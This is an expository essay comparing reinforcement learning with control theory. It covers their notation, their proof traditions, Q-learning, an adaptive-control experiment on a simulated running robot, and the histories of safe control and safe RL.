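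Whether an optimal policy is stable depends on how the designer defines the cost. RL usually discounts future costs, while control theorists often don't. In this example, if the discount factor is below one third, the optimal policy lets the deviation grow without limit, because later deviations hardly count. At 0.3, the deviation grows by 8% a step. RL researchers typically use values near 0.99, which keep the system in this example stable.

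Control theorists have long been wary of optimality. Vernade and colleagues describe RL as almost synonymous with seeking optimality, whereas control has historically put stability first. Doyle's 1978 paper, whose entire abstract is "There are none," showed that a standard optimal controller has no guaranteed stability margins.

### Simulators and plants

Vernade and colleagues attribute much of the separation to where each community tested its ideas. Reinforcement learning grew up mainly in computer science, where a program can interact with a simulator millions of times without damaging anything. Its researchers therefore concentrated on how fast an algorithm converges, how much data it needs and how well it explores. Engineers developed control methods for physical systems, where optimality was often desirable but not essential.

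The two communities also came to expect different kinds of results. Control researchers typically expect a paper to include a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee of stability or safety, while RL researchers typically expect a good score on a standard benchmark or success on a task where older methods fail. In 2019 Richard Sutton, one of RL's founders, argued that general methods with a lot of computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Many RL researchers accept this "bitter lesson", as he called it, whereas a control theorist may spend months using such knowledge to find a Lyapunov function for one type of machine.

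This account fits academia better than industry. Refineries adopted model predictive control long before theorists had a general proof of its stability. RL theorists also publish proofs.

The two communities have also tended to prove different things. Matni and colleagues report that, with few exceptions, work on adaptive control before the 2000s was about whether the error shrinks to zero in the long run. Learning theorists ask how large the error can still be after a given amount of data. That is more useful to someone who has measured a car's brakes in 24 stops and must decide how late it can brake on the next one.

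### The same symbols with different meanings

A reader who moves from one literature to the other has to relearn some of the notation. Vernade and colleagues list many differences, including these:

| Symbol or word | In RL | In control |
|---|---|---|
| r | The reward | The reference signal that the output should follow |
| V | The value function | A Lyapunov function |
| J | A reward to maximise | A cost to minimise |
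| Continuous | States or actions that vary smoothly | A process that runs on, as opposed to a batch |

The two communities sometimes use different names for the same ideas. RL researchers distinguish model-based from model-free methods, and control theorists make a similar distinction between indirect and direct ones. Bertsekas, in *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, treats "neuro-dynamic programming" and "reinforcement learning" as names for the same methods, and Annaswamy and Fradkov list "approximate dynamic programming" and "adaptive dynamic programming" as further names.

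"Safe" is ambiguous even within RL. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) call "safe RL" "heavily overloaded" and find four meanings in the literature. An agent may count as safe because it performs consistently, because it respects constraints, because its objective matches what people want, or because people can intervene. A barrier function addresses only constraints, so it can keep a robot from hitting anyone while the robot still pursues a badly chosen goal.

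Hsu and colleagues blame differences in terminology and background for "a certain degree of fragmentation" and for "occasional reinvention of existing ideas". They are writing about safe control as a whole, so they also mean divisions among specialists in reachability, barrier functions and predictive control. Researchers have repeatedly rediscovered Nagumo's theorem, for example.

Another example is the principle of optimism, which many RL algorithms use to explore efficiently. The program assumes that an action it has rarely tried is as good as the data still allow, so it tries the action and learns how good it is. Vernade and colleagues say that the control and statistics communities discovered this principle independently, citing papers from 1982 and 1985. Optimism can be dangerous when a vehicle is near a wall, because a safe controller has to assume the worst about the brakes.

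### Reinforcement learning explained to control engineers

Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning at the American Control Conference in Boston that June, and a control engineering magazine printed their paper, *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, the following April. The paper divided control problems into two classes, tracking and optimisation. In tracking, the designer knows what the output should be, as when a cruise control holds 20 m/s. In optimisation, the designer knows only what counts as a good result. For example, the designer of a walking robot can easily say that it should move forward, keep its balance and not damage itself, but can't easily specify the path of every limb.

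Adaptive control had dealt almost entirely with tracking. Sutton and colleagues acknowledged that tracking was easier to analyse and gave more reliable controllers in many applications. Most adaptive methods for optimisation estimated a model and then recomputed the best controller at every step, which took a great deal of computation. Q-learning avoids this by updating an estimate Q of how much reward will follow each action a in each state x:

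new Q(x, a) = Q(x, a) + β·[r + γ·(highest Q in the next state) − Q(x, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and β sets the speed of learning. The update requires no model of how the system works. Suppose the current estimate is 5, the reward is 1 and the highest estimate in the next state is 10. With γ at 0.9 and β at 0.1, the bracket equals 5 and the new estimate is 5.5.

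Christopher Watkins, who invented Q-learning, had proved that its estimates converge to the correct values if the number of states and actions is finite, the learning rate β shrinks suitably, and the program keeps trying every action in every state. Sutton and colleagues called the last condition weak, because any algorithm able to solve the problem would have to meet it. But it requires a program driving a car toward a wall to keep trying the accelerator. Their paper does not discuss safety during learning.

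Sutton and colleagues also said that nobody knew how far the convergence guarantees extended to approximations of Q, such as neural networks. Thirty-five years later, Vernade and colleagues report that the usual updates can diverge with neural networks and that popular algorithms still have no convergence guarantee. They consider these algorithms less mature than control algorithms or RL for small or linear problems.

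### Control theorists return to learning

According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, researchers first recognized strong ties between RL and adaptive optimal control in the early 1990s. Yet in 2019 Matni and colleagues wrote that until recently there had been "relatively little contact between the two research communities". A few people had evidently seen the connection without bringing the fields together.

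Control theorists became more interested in RL after RL programs learned to play video games and Go in the mid-2010s and researchers began applying the same methods to robots. Matni and colleagues urged control theorists to take part, because failures in the physical world could be catastrophic. They argued that the problems were familiar. Like an RL program, a self-tuning regulator, a type of adaptive controller from the 1970s, starts with a rough model or policy, collects data and refines it.

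Some theorists went back to the linear-quadratic regulator as a test case because dynamic programming solves it exactly. Matni and colleagues describe a result showing that, for one family of linear systems, standard model-free methods need more data than a simple model-based method, by at least a factor of the number of state variables. For those systems, the control theorist's habit of starting with a model saves data as well as making proofs easier. The result does not show that this holds for every system.

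The two communities also began to meet at the annual Learning for Dynamics and Control conference, which started in 2019 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which describes a safety filter for motor racing, cites a paper on ISAACS from the fifth conference. ISAACS trains an actor-critic learner against an adversary, and its acronym recalls Rufus Isaacs and his pursuit games.

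Older venues have also become more mixed. *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robot Control using Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions* (2023) draws on barrier function work published at a control conference and Lyapunov-based RL work published at a leading machine learning conference. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) lists the neural reachability method of Feng and colleagues as a 2026 Conference on Robot Learning paper.

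### A running robot with less friction

Vernade and colleagues, who come from both fields, tested a combination of the two on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains two kinds of neural network, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The robot learned to run in about 200,000 steps, and its performance then stayed roughly level until training stopped at a million steps.

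The trained policy then ran unchanged for another 200,000 steps. After that, the experimenters halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might. Performance dropped drastically because the policy's torques were right only for the old friction. The gait was still suitable, so a policy that chose joint angles instead of torques would not have needed to change.

Vernade and colleagues therefore trained a second policy to choose the desired angles and let a simple controller turn them into torques:

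torque = (desired angle − actual angle) + k·(joint speed)

With k fixed at zero, this policy did as well as the original before the change and only slightly better than the original after it. Model-reference adaptive control then adjusted k. This method compares each joint's motion with that of a reference model, which was fitted to 200,000 steps recorded before the change. If friction used to slow a joint by 0.4 for each unit of speed and now slows it by only 0.2, setting k to −0.2 supplies the missing 0.2. With this adjustment, the joints behaved much as before, and the unchanged policy could control the robot effectively again.

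The experiment shows that a learned gait and an adaptive controller can each handle part of the task, but the conditions were favourable. Vernade and colleagues knew that only the damping would change, so they adapted only the gain that compensates for it, much as the modern X-15 controller could adapt to the fault its designers simulated. They also had to adapt the gain extremely slowly to prevent instability. They did not compare the combination with a policy that keeps learning after the change, and they say theirs is not the only possible solution.

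The adaptive controller's usual guarantee no longer held in the combined controller. The robot's feet strike the ground in ways that no linear reference model can reproduce, so the error between the model and the robot became too large to be informative. Vernade and colleagues used the one-step prediction error instead, which made the method work, but the proof for linear systems no longer applied. The evidence for the combined controller is therefore a benchmark result on a task with no safety constraint.

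### Which field is younger?

Publication counts are a poor guide to the age of either field. Brunke and colleagues give a figure of over a thousand safe RL publications but name no database or search term. Since "safe RL" has at least four meanings, a different search could give a very different total. Separate counts for the two fields would also include some papers twice, because a paper that trains a policy inside a barrier filter belongs to both. Annaswamy and Fradkov mention thousands of publications on adaptive control over seventy years, but most of those are about stability and learning parameters, not about keeping a system out of a failure set.

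That distinction is the basis of an argument that safe control is younger than it seems. In 2019, Ames and colleagues wrote that control theory had paid much less attention to safety than to liveness, and that researchers now had the tools to raise safety to the same "level of maturity", which implies that it was not there yet. The refined version of the modern barrier function came out in 2017, the same year as Constrained Policy Optimization. The main theorem of the 2017 paper omitted the condition on the gradient of h that its proof needed, and Ames and colleagues made the condition explicit two years later. Perkins and Barto had already used Lyapunov functions to make RL safe in 2002, five years before anyone published a control barrier function.

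Barrier functions are only one part of safe control, and they are not entirely new. Ames and colleagues note that viability theorists had already considered the condition ḣ ≥ −h throughout a safe set, which is the modern condition with α(h) = h. Target tubes and predictive control, which are also part of safe control, are even older.

Safe RL is also arguably older than the label "young" suggests. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez trace its cost-based definition to constrained Markov decision processes, which operations researchers were studying by 1970. By 2015 there was enough work on safe RL for García and Fernández to survey and classify. But learning under a limit on the risk of failure came decades after the operations researchers' work on delays and shortages.

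Dates from earlier sections put the two histories side by side:

| | Safe control | Safe RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical basis | Nagumo's theorem, 1942; target tubes, 1971 | Constrained decision processes, by 1970 |
| An early method of its own | Shell's predictive control, 1973 | Heger's worst-case Q-learning, 1994 |
| A widely used recent method | Modern barrier functions, 2014–2017 | Constrained Policy Optimization, 2017 |

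The contrast Gu and colleagues draw is sharpest between the oldest parts of safe control and the newest parts of safe RL. The two fields' recent methods are about the same age. Their histories differ more in practical use, where predictive control has a head start of decades.
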